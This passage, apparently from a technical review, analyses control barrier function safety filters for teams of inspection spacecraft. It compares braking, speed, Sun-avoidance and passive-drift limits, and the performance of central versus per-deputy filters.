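| Stay in the area | Within 1,000 m of the chief | Braking distance |
| Limit speed along each axis (three formulas) | 1 m/s | Unchanged |
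| Do not drift into the chief if thrust fails | For 500 s | Unchanged |
| Pairs: stay clear of each other | 10 m between centers | Braking distance, both brake |
| Pairs: no Sun behind another deputy | At least 30° away | Braking distance |
| Pairs: do not drift into each other if thrust fails | For 500 s | Unchanged |

The rules are based on requirements that Hobbs and others had drawn up from satellite operators' concerns. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a single servicing spacecraft in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*. They turned the European Space Agency's guidelines for close-range flight into barrier functions and tested them in simulated captures of a tumbling target.

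Dunlap and colleagues tested their list in a simulation with five deputies, using a conventional controller instead of a neural network. The controller drove the deputies at the chief for 1,000 seconds and then directed them beyond the maximum range for another 2,000. The filter kept the deputies within all the limits in the table.

### Stopping before the chief

To work out a stopping distance, the designer needs to know how hard a deputy can brake. One newton on 12 kilograms gives 0.0833 meters per second squared, but natural motion can use up part of that. Dunlap and colleagues subtract the worst case, a deputy at the maximum range $r$ of 1,000 meters moving at the axis speed limit $v$ of 1 meter per second:

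$$a = \frac{u_{\max}}{m} - 3n^2 r - 2nv = 0.0833 - 0.0032 - 0.0021 \approx 0.078 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

This figure is somewhat cautious because the natural terms are smaller close to the chief. It is also based on braking with only one thruster axis, although a deputy approaching diagonally could use two or three.

A deputy closing at speed $v$ stays clear of the chief if its distance $\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert$, minus its stopping distance $v^2/2a$, is still at least 10 meters. Solving for speed gives the limit that the filter enforces:

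$$h = \sqrt{2a\,(\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert - 10)} + v_r \geq 0.$$

Here $v_r$ is the velocity component along the line from the chief to the deputy, and it is negative when the deputy approaches. For an approaching deputy, the square-root condition is equivalent to $2ad - v^2 \geq 0$, the simpler barrier function for a vehicle heading toward an obstacle. When the deputy flies away, the simpler version would treat a high speed as dangerous because it squares the speed, while the square-root version allows it.

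Because $h$ contains velocity, thrust appears in its rate of change. On the edge of the safe set, $v_r = -\sqrt{2a(\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert - 10)}$, and differentiating gives

$$\dot{h} = \dot{v}_r - a.$$

To keep $h$ from falling, the deputy must accelerate outward at $a$ or more. It can always do that, because $a$ is the acceleration left over in the worst case. This makes the braking form enforceable, unlike the plain distance rule.

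High-order barrier functions are another way to bring thrust into the condition. In their simplest form, they limit the closing speed to a constant $k$ times the remaining distance. The designer has to choose a $k$ small enough for the deputy to stop in time. With $k = 0.1$ per second, for example, a deputy 20 meters from the line could approach at 2 meters per second but would need 25.6 meters to stop. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) applied a high-order version of the chief limit to five simulated deputies under conventional control, and the limit held. The paper notes, however, that this method does not itself guarantee enough thrust to obey the limit.

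The braking form also needs an accurate position. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew a laboratory quadrotor in place of one deputy, with the same 10-meter limit and a conventional controller that drove it toward the chief. The filter kept the simulated deputy outside the limit when it used simulated positions, but when it used the quadrotor's noisy measured positions, the deputy crossed the limit and then settled around 10 meters.

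### Speed and range

The speed rule lets a deputy fly faster the farther it is from the chief:

$$\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert \leq 0.2 + 2n\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert.$$

This gives a limit of 0.22 meters per second at 11 meters and 0.41 at 100 meters. The deputy in the opening example, which closes at 1 meter per second from 11 meters away, has already broken the speed rule but not the separation rule. Dunlap and colleagues give two reasons for the speed rule: a fault at low speed does less harm, and a slow deputy gets a better look at the surface.

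The speed limit can go into the filter unchanged if the thrusters can slow a deputy at least as fast as the limit drops during its approach. With the 2023 values, the worst case requires a deceleration of about 0.008 meters per second squared, a tenth of what the thrusters can provide. The same kind of check applies to the speed limits on each axis, which protect the spacecraft's structure.

A deputy that obeys the speed rule needs only about 0.3 meters to stop when it gets near the 10-meter line, so it reaches the braking limit only within that distance of the line. It still needs the braking limit, because the speed rule alone would let it fly into the chief at 0.22 meters per second.

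Speed limits also affect the inspection. In the laboratory study, Dunlap and colleagues added the filter to a network that had trained without one. The filter intervened often to enforce the speed limits, and the simulated deputy missed some of the points but used 10 meters per second less delta-v than it did without the filter.

The maximum range limit works like the chief limit, except that it restricts how fast a deputy can move away from the chief rather than toward it. A deputy flying straight outward at 1 meter per second has to start braking 6.4 meters before it reaches the 1,000-meter limit.

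### Keeping the Sun out of view

Sunlight can blind a sensor, so the Sun must stay outside the sensor's 60-degree field of view, which means at least 30 degrees from its axis. Every sensor in the 2023 study points at the chief, so a deputy can keep the Sun out of view only by staying out of a cone that has its tip at the chief and opens away from the Sun.

The cone covers about 7 percent of all directions from the chief, and it turns once per orbit as the Sun appears to circle. At 100 meters from the chief, the cone's edge moves at up to 0.1 meters per second, so a deputy that stays in one place in the orbital plane will eventually have to move to avoid it. The filter again uses a braking formula, based on the distance from the deputy to the nearest point on the cone and the speed at which the two approach each other.

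### Drifting safely after a failure

None of these limits helps if the thrusters stop working. Passive safety is the property that a spacecraft which loses thrust will not drift into anything. Dunlap and colleagues enforce it for a limited time $T$ of 500 seconds:

$$h = \min_{0 \leq t \leq T} \lVert\mathbf{p}(t)\rVert - 10 \geq 0,$$

where $\mathbf{p}(t)$ is the path the deputy would follow from its present position and velocity with its thrusters off. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations have an exact solution for this path, so the filter doesn't need to simulate it step by step. Thrust enters the condition because it changes the velocity, and with it the whole path.

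Motion perpendicular to the orbital plane makes the easiest example, because it does not depend on the other two directions:

$$z(t) = z_0\cos nt + \frac{\dot{z}_0}{n}\sin nt.$$

Consider a deputy 100 meters from the chief in this direction and moving straight toward it. Its limits allow very different speeds.

| Limit | Highest closing speed at 100 m |
|---|---|
| Braking before the chief | 3.7 m/s |
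| Axis speed | 1 m/s |
| Speed rule | 0.41 m/s |
| Drift for 500 s | 0.16 m/s |

The drift rule is by far the strictest rule for this approach, but it is less strict for approaches from some other directions. For example, a deputy 100 meters ahead of the chief that flies straight back toward it at 0.4 meters per second and then loses thrust will miss by more than 20 meters, because the Coriolis effect bends its path.

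Because the test covers only 500 seconds, it can miss a later close approach. A deputy at rest 100 meters to the side of the orbital plane passes, since without thrust it would still be 87 meters away after 500 seconds. But it would keep moving toward the plane and come within 10 meters of the chief after about 1,430 seconds. As Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge, only an unlimited $T$ guarantees safety for all time.

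This gap matters mainly when the thrusters fail, because the deputy may then have only the guaranteed 500 seconds of safety, about 8 percent of an orbit. That leaves little time to restart a failed spacecraft from the ground. While the thrusters work, the filter detects a collision 500 seconds ahead, and a sideways velocity change of about 0.02 meters per second is enough to turn a direct hit into a 10-meter miss.

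Mission planners sometimes use much longer periods. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) sets 48 hours for CAPSTONE 02, a mission in lunar orbit, and requires the drifting spacecraft's estimated position to stay outside the forbidden zone with 99 percent confidence. The two periods are hard to compare because spacecraft in such an orbit take days to go around the Moon. Unlike the formula in the 2023 study, the lunar method allows for errors in the estimated position.

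Checking a longer period does not have to add constraints. *Safe and Optimal N-Spacecraft Swarm Reconfiguration in Non-Keplerian Cislunar Orbits* (2025) checks the drift path at many moments but keeps only the worst one as a constraint. Dunlap and colleagues' formula takes a minimum, which has the same effect.

### Two deputies that both brake

The limits on pairs follow the same patterns, with one important change. If two deputies approach each other and both brake at $a$, their closing speed falls at $2a$. They therefore need only half the distance, $v^2/4a$ instead of $v^2/2a$, and the 2 in the chief limit becomes a 4:

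$$h = \sqrt{4a\,(\lVert\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j\rVert - 10)} + v_{ij} \geq 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$ are the positions of the two deputies, and $v_{ij}$ is the rate at which the distance between them changes, which is negative when they approach each other.

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) gives a more general version for ground robots. Each robot has its own maximum acceleration, and the factor under the square root becomes $2(a_i + a_j)$. This factor is $4a$ for two equal deputies and $2a$ for a deputy and an obstacle that cannot brake, such as the chief. It would be $3a$ if one of the two deputies had only half the usual thrust.

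The table shows the distance two deputies need beyond the 10 meters between their centers. The last column gives the smallest distance from the chief at which the 2023 speed rule allows each deputy to fly fast enough.

| Closing speed | If both brake | If only one brakes | Distance from the chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 100 m |
| 2 m/s | 12.8 m | 25.6 m | 390 m |
| 3.46 m/s | 38.4 m | 76.8 m | 746 m |

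The last row shows the fastest approach that the axis limits allow. A deputy moving at 1 meter per second along all three axes has a speed of 1.73 meters per second, so two such deputies flying head-on approach each other at 3.46 meters per second. They need 38.4 meters to stop, so they can reach the edge of the pair limit only when their centers are within about 48 meters of each other. The filter may begin to reduce thrust a little earlier, because the barrier condition tightens before the edge. At 100 meters from the chief, where the speed rule is stricter, deputies can reach the edge only within about 12 meters of each other.

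The formula guarantees separation only if both deputies brake. Suppose two deputies are closing at 2 meters per second and are 12.8 meters from the 10-meter line, which puts them on the edge of the safe set. If only one of them brakes, they will still be closing at about 1.4 meters per second when they cross the line. This could happen if a deputy has lost thrust or needs its thrust to obey another limit at the same moment. A designer could avoid the problem by using $2a$ for pairs too, but each deputy would then have to leave twice the stopping distance.

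In the 2023 list, the pairwise drift rule partly protects against this. It uses the same formula as the rule for the chief, but with the distance between two drifting deputies instead of the distance to the chief. Two deputies closing head-on at 2 meters per second from 12.8 meters beyond the line would cross it within seven seconds of losing thrust, so the drift rule forbids the approach long before the braking limit would.

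However, the drift rule assumes that both deputies lose thrust together. If only one fails, the other may still maneuver into the failed craft's path, and its filter relies on braking by a neighbor that can no longer brake. *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems* (Guffanti and D'Amico, 2022) plans for a sudden loss of control by any spacecraft in a group. It describes each drift path by the constants of its orbit, so that one function can replace a long series of checks at separate moments. The method plans whole trajectories, though, rather than checking commands one at a time as a filter does.

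The remaining pair rule requires the line between any two deputies to stay at least 30 degrees from the direction of the Sun, because a deputy might turn to look at a teammate. Either deputy might be the one looking, so the rule excludes two opposite cones, which cover about 13 percent of the line's possible directions. The rule applies even when no deputy is looking at another, and it was the hardest one for separate filters to keep.

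### What changed for the learned deputies

When Dunlap and colleagues later trained neural networks to control several deputies, they kept only one of the three pair rules.

| Limit | 2023, conventional control | Later study, learned control |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the chief | 10 m | 15 m (larger chief) |
| Distance between deputies | 10 m | 10 m |
| Speed at 100 m from the chief | 0.41 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
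| Speed along each axis | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Maximum range | 1,000 m | 800 m |
| Sensor and Sun | 30°, by changing position | 20°, by turning |
| Drift toward the chief | 500 s | 500 s |
| Sun behind another deputy | 30° | None |
| Drift toward another deputy | 500 s | None |
| Total fuel | 20 m/s, switching filter | Only a cost in the reward |
| Component temperature | None | At most 10 °C |
| Battery | None | At least 1 kJ |
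| Turning rate about each axis | None | 2° per second |

The study gives no reason for leaving out the two pair rules. The Sun rule had little purpose in this task because the deputies inspect the chief, not each other. Dropping the drift rule matters more because the braking limit is now the only one that applies to pairs of deputies, so their separation depends entirely on both of them braking.

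The new speed rule also lets two deputies 100 meters from the chief approach each other at 1.94 meters per second, up from 0.81. Higher speeds leave less acceleration for braking. With the new values, the 2023 formula gives about 0.071 meters per second squared instead of 0.078. The two deputies would then need about 13 meters to stop if both brake and 27 meters if only one does.

The speed rule itself is also harder to enforce. In the worst-case check, enforcing it with the new values takes 97 percent of the available acceleration, compared with about 10 percent before. The check somewhat overstates the difficulty because it assumes a speed that the rule would allow only beyond the 800-meter range.

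When orientation is modeled, the deputies can keep the Sun out of view by turning the sensor, so they no longer have to stay out of the cone behind the chief. But the filter also has to enforce limits on heat and power. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) developed these limits in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* for a single spacecraft that only turns.

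A deputy can reach its battery limit long before an inspection ends. Each deputy uses 15 watts and starts with 5 to 7 kilojoules, so if its solar panels face away from the Sun, it reaches the 1-kilojoule limit in four to seven minutes. Panels pointed straight at the Sun supply about 45 watts. In the earlier single-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues put the panels and the sensor on the same side of the spacecraft, so the battery rule favored turning that side toward the Sun while the pointing rule favored turning it away. The study with several deputies puts them on opposite sides.

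Torque affects a component's temperature only indirectly. It changes the turning rate, which changes the orientation, which changes how much heat the component absorbs and therefore its temperature. The designer would have to differentiate the temperature limit three times before torque appeared in it. Dunlap and colleagues reduce this to two by adding small terms for the angles to the Sun and the Earth, which make the limit slightly stricter when the component faces either of them. These terms use up less than a tenth of a degree of the temperature margin.

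A limit that works alone may still fail in combination with others. McQuinn and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of one turning spacecraft, each starting from a random state that met every limit, with no commands from a primary controller. The filter kept all the limits that counted in 98.32 percent of them. The Sun limit was involved in about half the failures, and failures were more common when a reaction wheel started near its top speed. A wheel at top speed cannot speed up further, so the filter probably lacked the torque to turn the sensor away from the Sun.

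That success rate excludes the requirement to keep an antenna pointed toward the ground station. McQuinn and colleagues gave this requirement a slack variable because it conflicted with the others most often. When they moved the slack to the Sun limit and repeated one of the simulations, the filter kept the antenna in position but let the sensor point too close to the Sun.

In the study with several learned deputies, every limit except the two on separation has slack. When limits conflict, the filter can therefore let a deputy point its sensor at the Sun, run down its battery or enter a path on which it would drift into the chief.

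## One central filter or one filter per deputy

The collision limit for two deputies holds only if both brake, so the braking has to be divided between them. A central filter divides it by calculating both commands together. When each deputy has its own filter, neither filter controls the other deputy's thrusters, so the designer has to divide the braking in advance.

### What each filter receives

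Dunlap and colleagues compared the two arrangements in their 2023 study. Their central filter receives every deputy's position, velocity and requested command, then chooses all the thrusts at once (fifteen numbers for a team of five). In the decentralized version, each filter still receives every deputy's position and velocity, but it receives only its own deputy's request and chooses only that deputy's three thrusts. It therefore has no information about what the other deputies will do next.

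Separate filters let the deputies operate more independently. With a central filter, each deputy must send its request to one computer and wait for a checked command before it can act, so a deputy that loses the link gets no checked command. Separate filters also need a link, but only to share positions and velocities.

A separate filter has all the information it needs to enforce a limit that involves only one deputy, such as its distance from the chief. Pairwise constraints are harder because each one also depends on the other deputy's thrust, which the filter neither controls nor receives as an input.

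### Dividing a pairwise condition

For two deputies flying straight at each other, differentiating the pairwise barrier function gives a condition of the form

$$c + a_i + a_j \geq 0.$$

Here $a_i$ is the acceleration that deputy $i$'s thrust adds along the line between the two deputies. It is positive if the thrust pushes them apart and negative if it drives them together, and $a_j$ is the same quantity for deputy $j$. The number $c$ collects everything that the thrusters cannot change at this moment. Without the small terms from natural motion, it is

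$$c = \gamma h - \frac{2a\,|v_{ij}|}{\sqrt{4a(d - 10)}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the deputies' centers and $a$ is the 0.078 meters per second squared of braking that a deputy can always provide. The first term is the rate at which the barrier condition lets $h$ fall. The second is the rate at which $h$ is already falling because the deputies are approaching each other.

Suppose the centers are 42 meters apart, the deputies are closing at 1 meter per second, and $\gamma$ is again 0.05 per second. Then $c$ is about 0.06 meters per second squared. Neither deputy has to brake yet, and they may even accelerate toward each other, as long as their contributions sum to at least −0.06.

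A separate filter on deputy $i$ has to choose $a_i$ without access to $a_j$, so the designer must assume a value for $a_j$. The simplest choice is zero, which treats the other deputy as drifting. Each filter then allows its own deputy to contribute −0.06. If both deputies do so, the left side of the condition is 0.06 − 0.06 − 0.06 = −0.06, which violates the condition even though each command passed its own filter.

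An equal split avoids this. Each filter allows its deputy at most half of the total, −0.03, so the sum can never fall below zero. The designer can instead assume the worst case, in which the other deputy thrusts toward this one at its full 0.083. Each deputy must then brake at 0.023 or more, even though the pair does not need to brake at all.

The table also includes the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is zero, $c$ is −0.156, and the two deputies must brake at a combined 0.156. All values are in meters per second squared.

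| Assumption about the other deputy | Least contribution allowed when c = 0.06 | Left side if both deputies use it | Braking demanded of each on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | −0.06 | −0.06 (broken) | 0.156 (impossible) |
| It does its half | −0.03 | 0 | 0.078 |
| It thrusts this way at full power | +0.023 | +0.106 | 0.239 (impossible) |

Only the equal split works in both situations. A deputy gets 0.083 from one thruster axis and at most 0.144 from all three used diagonally, so neither of the other assumptions leaves a usable command on the edge.

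Under the equal split, a deputy cannot use the part of the allowance that its partner leaves over. Suppose deputy $i$ requests no thrust while deputy $j$ requests full thrust toward it. With separate filters, $j$ may contribute only −0.03. A central filter only has to keep the sum at −0.06 or above. The smallest change that does this leaves $j$'s contribution at about −0.07, much closer to its request, but requires $i$ to back away at about 0.01.

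Splitting a condition like this comes from work on ground robots. In earlier barrier-function filters for robot teams, the robots shared responsibility for avoiding collisions equally. Wang and colleagues extended the idea to robots with different abilities by giving each one a share in proportion to its acceleration limit, so identical robots take half each. The two robots' separate conditions add up to the pairwise condition, so if each robot satisfies its own, the pair satisfies the pairwise condition too.

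How much each deputy must brake also depends on which terms the pair divides. In one of the three methods that Wang and colleagues propose, each robot is responsible for the part of the change in $h$ that its own motion causes. This can require too much braking from one deputy. If deputy $i$ flies toward a stationary deputy $j$ and the pair is on the edge, the whole decrease in $h$ comes from $i$'s motion, and $i$ would have to brake at 0.156. A second method pools all the terms before dividing them, as in the table, so $i$ brakes at 0.078 while $j$ backs away at the same rate. The third method pools only the terms that depend on the acceleration limits, which gives the same result in this example. Wang and colleagues extended the third method to robots that have to estimate their neighbors' limits, and tested their approach in simulation and on four ground robots of two types.

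A filter that assumes the worst about other agents can still be useful if it has a fallback. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) have each agent first look for a command that is safe whatever the others do. If one agent finds such a command, the whole team satisfies the condition. If none does, every agent stays close to a policy already known to be safe, and the agents split the remaining safety margin equally.

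Deputies also need a fallback, because the worst-case assumption demands more than full thrust as soon as $c$ is negative, which is when the pair first has to brake. In one of Lederer and colleagues' simulations, two agents pulled a shared load, and the worst-case search failed mainly when an agent was close to its limit. In another, two to four agents had to avoid each other under random disturbances. They still sometimes broke the limit, and did so more often as the number of agents grew.

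### The convention in the 2023 study

Dunlap and colleagues do not state what their decentralized filters assumed about the other deputies' thrust. The closest evidence is a software framework that Ravaioli and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Dunlap study, published a year earlier. They gave each of five deputies its own filter and set up the equations so that "only one deputy is controlled at a time". In each filter's model, all the other deputies drift. The 2023 study by Dunlap and colleagues does not cite this framework, so it is unknown whether its filters worked the same way.

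Treating the others as drifting is the unsafe choice in the example above, yet every limit held in Ravaioli and colleagues' 2,000-second simulation with aggressive conventional controllers, possibly because a second error offsets the first. Once $c$ is negative, each filter makes its own deputy supply the whole correction, so two deputies together brake twice as hard as the condition requires. In a simple head-on approach, this extra braking starts early enough to keep the pair away from the edge.

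But the two errors cancel only if both deputies are free to brake. If one needs its thrust to stay within another limit, the pair moves closer to the edge, and the other deputy's filter may require up to 0.156, which its thrusters cannot deliver.

### The test with 2,000 starts

Dunlap and colleagues first ran the decentralized filters through the same five-deputy demonstration as the central filter. The separate filters also kept the deputies within every limit for the full 3,000 seconds, although the deputies moved slightly differently than under the central filter.

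A single run provides little information about rare failures, so Dunlap and colleagues also simulated both arrangements with five deputies from the same 2,000 starting conditions, for 500 seconds each. They chose the starting conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over the range of each variable, and replaced any that already broke a rule. The deputies received no requests from a primary controller. A run counted as a failure if any deputy broke a limit or the optimizer could not find a command that met every condition.

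| Arrangement | Rules enforced | Successful runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central filter | All | 100% | 0 |
| Separate filters | All | 90.95% | 181 |
| Separate filters | All except the pairwise Sun rule | 100% | 0 |

All 181 failures involved the pairwise Sun rule, which keeps the line between any two deputies at least 30 degrees from the direction of the Sun. None came from the collision limits. The gap between 91 and 100 percent is far too large to be chance. The demonstration was unlikely to reveal it, because filters that fail from 9 percent of starts will usually pass a test from one start.

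The central filter and the separate filters without the Sun rule each had no failures in 2,000 runs. This gives about 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate of each is below 0.15 percent, or roughly one in 670, but only for starts drawn in the same way and flights under the same conditions.

Those conditions were easier than an inspection in two ways. Most of the learned deputies described earlier took 4,000 to 5,000 seconds to inspect the chief, eight to ten times as long as these runs. Their networks also requested thrust throughout, while the filters in this test never had to oppose a controller steering toward a limit. The test included no learned controller, and a network could steer the deputies into arrangements that the sampling rarely or never produced.

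### Why the separate filters failed

According to Dunlap and colleagues, the Sun rule's formula relies on each deputy accelerating as hard as it can to stay out of the forbidden cone. A deputy that must also satisfy a conflicting limit may be unable to accelerate that hard. The other deputies' filters have no information about this conflict, so they do not compensate, and eventually a filter fails. The central filter accounts for all the limits and can move a different deputy instead.

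In a simple version of the problem, three deputies are in a row, with A in the middle, B approaching from the left and C from the right. Each pair needs 0.05 meters per second squared of acceleration to separate it.

- If A's filter treats the others as drifting, A must accelerate to the right at 0.05 to get away from B and to the left at 0.05 to get away from C. No command does both.
- With an equal split, A must accelerate at 0.025 in both directions, which is just as impossible.
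- A central filter leaves A alone and has B and C each brake at 0.05.

The equal split guarantees that two deputies will be safe if both do their half, but a deputy with several neighbors may not be able to do its half for all of them at once.

This example applies equally to collisions, but the pairwise Sun rule creates such conflicts far more easily. The collision limit has no effect until two deputies are fairly close, while the Sun rule applies at any distance. Its forbidden cones also turn with the Sun, by about 29 degrees during a 500-second run. If the deputies held still, the cones would sweep over roughly 9 percent of the directions the rule initially allowed, and a team of five has ten pairs whose lines could be in their path. Two deputies 500 meters apart may need a relative speed of about 0.5 meters per second to stay ahead of a cone's edge. A deputy may therefore have to move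 in different directions for different neighbors, even when all of them are far away.

### Changing or dropping the rule

Dunlap and colleagues suggest two remedies for separate filters: adjusting the strengthening function $\alpha$, and removing or relaxing the pairwise Sun rule when necessary. They tested only removing the rule for the whole run.

A gentler strengthening function makes the filter act earlier. In the example with two deputies 42 meters apart, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.02 per second changes $c$ from 0.06 to about −0.006, so the pair would already have to brake slightly. Over time, this keeps the deputies slower and farther from the edge, which leaves them more thrust to spare.

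In any given state, however, a smaller $\gamma$ makes every condition stricter and leaves fewer commands to choose from. Deputy A, in the middle of the row, would face contradictory demands sooner, although smaller ones. A test would be needed to show whether the earlier braking prevents more failures than the stricter conditions cause. Adjusting $\gamma$ makes no difference at the edge itself, where $h$ is zero.

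Dropping the Sun rule solved the problem completely in the test, and it has no drawback in a mission where the deputies never look at each other. If they do need to, for example to check a teammate for damage, dropping the rule leaves the sensor unprotected. Relaxing the rule only during a conflict would keep most of that protection, but the filter would need a way to decide which limit to relax.

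### Slack variables and priority

Dunlap and colleagues used slack variables for this in their later study with learned controllers. With them, the filter minimizes

$$\lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 + \sum_k w\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the amount by which the command may fall short of condition $k$ and the weight $w$ is $10^{12}$. Even a shortfall of 0.001 adds a million to the total, while changing a thrust command from full power in one direction to full power in the other, along all three axes, adds only 12.

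The two collision conditions have no slack, so they rank above everything else. The study gives the lower-ranked limits equal weight, so none takes priority over another. If two of them require 0.05 in opposite directions, the penalty is smallest when neither is met and each falls short by 0.05.

When conflicting conditions have different units, the units affect which one gives way. The battery condition is measured in energy and the speed condition in velocity, so equal weights do not mean that the two limits matter equally to the mission. A designer who wanted the Sun limit to give way before the battery limit would have to choose different weights.

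Slack ensures that conflicts among the lower limits never leave the filter without a command, but it does not coordinate the deputies. Suppose A, B and C have separate filters with an equal split, and slack on both pairwise conditions. A's filter would command no thrust, because the accelerations required by its two conditions cancel. B and C would each brake at 0.025, their half of the required acceleration, so each pair would get only half the separating acceleration it needs. A central filter would satisfy both conditions in full without using any slack.

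This option is not available for collisions between deputies. If A has to avoid B and C at the same time, a separate filter could still fail to find a command. Dunlap and colleagues do not describe what a deputy does in that case, or say whether the learned deputies used one central filter or one filter each. Their 100 percent success rates with three to five deputies therefore do not favor either arrangement. The study also dropped the pairwise Sun rule, the only rule that caused failures with separate filters in 2023.

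### Unequal shares

The split can be unequal. Any two shares that add up to 1 give back the pairwise condition when the two parts are added, as long as both filters use the same numbers.

An equal split is sometimes impossible. If one deputy has lost half its thrust, for example, it can brake at 0.039 and its partner at 0.078. With the limit adjusted for the fault, the pair must brake at 0.117 on the edge, and half of that, about 0.059, is more than the weaker deputy can provide. Wang and colleagues' proportional rule assigns a third of the braking to the weaker deputy and two-thirds to its partner, exactly as much as each can deliver. The rule requires both filters to have information about the fault.

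Unequal shares could also free a deputy caught between two others. If B and C each take full responsibility in their pairs with A, they each brake at 0.05 and A doesn't have to do anything, as with the central filter. No fixed list of shares would work for every arrangement, because a different deputy may be in the middle a few minutes later. But the filters could calculate the shares from the positions and velocities they all receive, so they would all get the same shares without exchanging commands.

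Work on other systems has tried shares that depend on the situation. Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, borrow Hamilton's rule from biology, which says that helping a relative pays if the benefit to the relative, weighted by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. In their version, the weight depends on how urgently each agent needs help. An agent's importance is

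$$w_i = \frac{\eta_i}{h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is its remaining safety margin and $\eta_i$ is a priority chosen by the designer. As the margin shrinks, the importance rises, and the agent's neighbors have to do more for it.

Butler and colleagues tested this in a simulation of two agents on a line. The agents tried to stay 1.4 units apart, but each had to remain within 0.5 units of the center, so they could not do both. When the designer gave the second agent a thousand times the priority of the first, it had a wider choice of safe commands, and both agents stayed within their limits. The underlying mathematical result applies when one agent has much higher priority than the others nearby. It is less useful when several agents are at risk of breaking their limits at the same time, and a wider choice for one agent does not guarantee that every agent has a safe command.

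The agents also need more communication than the separate filters in the 2023 study, because each one repeatedly exchanges numbers with its neighbors and their neighbors while it works out its command. Provided that each agent's own problem always has a solution, the underlying method, which Butler and colleagues take from earlier work, meets the shared conditions throughout and gradually approaches the commands that a central filter would choose for a fixed situation. For deputies, this would be a compromise between the two arrangements, with no single computer in charge but several rounds of messages before each command.

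### Planning a way to stop

All the filters so far check a command's immediate effect on the barrier functions. Another approach keeps a backup plan ready at all times and allows only commands that leave the plan usable. If no better command is available, the vehicle carries out the plan, so it always has a safe option.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, developed a decentralized filter of this kind for cars steered by neural networks. The backup plan is to brake as hard as possible to a standstill while following the planned route. At each step, every car broadcasts its state and route once, and each filter then does the following:

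1. It calculates the path that its own car and each nearby car would follow if they all braked now.
2. It finds how close each pair of braking paths would come, and subtracts the required clearance of 10 centimeters. The result is the pair's margin.
3. It gives its own car a share of the part of this margin that the two cars may use up in one step.
4. It looks for the command closest to the network's request that keeps the car within its share, assuming that the car brakes from the next step onward.
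5. If it finds no such command, the car brakes.

Suppose two cars' braking paths would come within 5.1 meters of each other. The margin is 5 meters, and with the setting Xu and colleagues used, the cars may together use up half of it, or 2.5 meters, in one step. They divide this according to which car is approaching the other. If one car is 20 meters behind another on the same road, the rear car gets about 84 percent, or 2.1 meters, because the car in front is driving away and needs less than an equal share.

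Xu and colleagues proved that this filter always has a safe command available if the cars start from a state in which the plan works. Braking satisfies all the conditions at once, so they cannot conflict the way the Sun rule conflicted with other limits in the 2023 spacecraft test.

They then tested the filter with deliberately unsafe networks, taken from early in training. Sixteen simulated cars drove around a roundabout and twelve crossed an intersection. Each filter went through 60 one-minute runs. The third column of the table shows the number of runs in which the cars reached a state where the braking plan would no longer have kept them clear of each other and the road's edges.

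| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the plan stopped working | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | None |
| Separate, no backup plan (five designs) | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 for each | 5 to 16 ms |
| Separate, backup plan, equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 14 ms |
| Separate, backup plan, Xu and colleagues' split | 0 | 0 of 60 | 13 ms |
| Central, backup plan | 0 | 0 of 60 | 81 ms |

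The five designs without a backup plan are the most similar to the spacecraft filters. They had to use slack in 18 to 59 percent of steps, and every collision followed a step in which the conditions had no common solution. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on slack, although conflicts are much more frequent in dense traffic than among a few deputies with hundreds of meters of space around them.

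Here the central filter was as safe as the separate filters and let cars through at about the same rate, but it took six times as long to compute. It also triggered emergency braking more than twice as often, because it stopped both cars of a pair when a separate filter would have stopped only its own. In the 2023 spacecraft study, the central filter did clearly better. The results probably differ because separate filters fail when they run out of acceptable commands, which cannot happen in Xu and colleagues' design. The 9 percent failure rate is therefore better evidence about the spacecraft study's conditions than about separate filters in general.

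The four runs with the equal split show another weakness. Adding the two parts is exact for rates of change at a single moment, but a filter acts in steps, and the effect of two movements over a whole step is not always the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two vehicles are side by side, 20 meters apart, and both move 2 meters forward. Either movement alone would increase the distance by 10 centimeters, but together they leave it unchanged. If each filter includes those 10 centimeters in its calculation, the vehicles end up closer together than either filter calculated. Xu and colleagues avoid this by having both filters measure along the same fixed direction.

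This error is small for slow deputies whose filters update once a second. If two deputies are 20 meters apart and each moves sideways by half a meter, their combined error in the distance is only about a centimeter. The error grows quickly with the length of the step, so it matters more for deputies that drift for a long time between burns.

A deputy cannot use the cars' plan unchanged, because a spacecraft that brakes to a stop beside the chief usually starts drifting again. The nearest equivalent to a parked car is a deputy on a parking ellipse, a closed path around the chief that needs no fuel under the linear model. The designer would have to show that every deputy can reach such a path safely and that deputies on different ellipses stay apart. The cars' guarantee also depends on an accurate model of their motion, every car taking part, and messages arriving without loss or delay.

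## How shared constraints grow with the number of deputies

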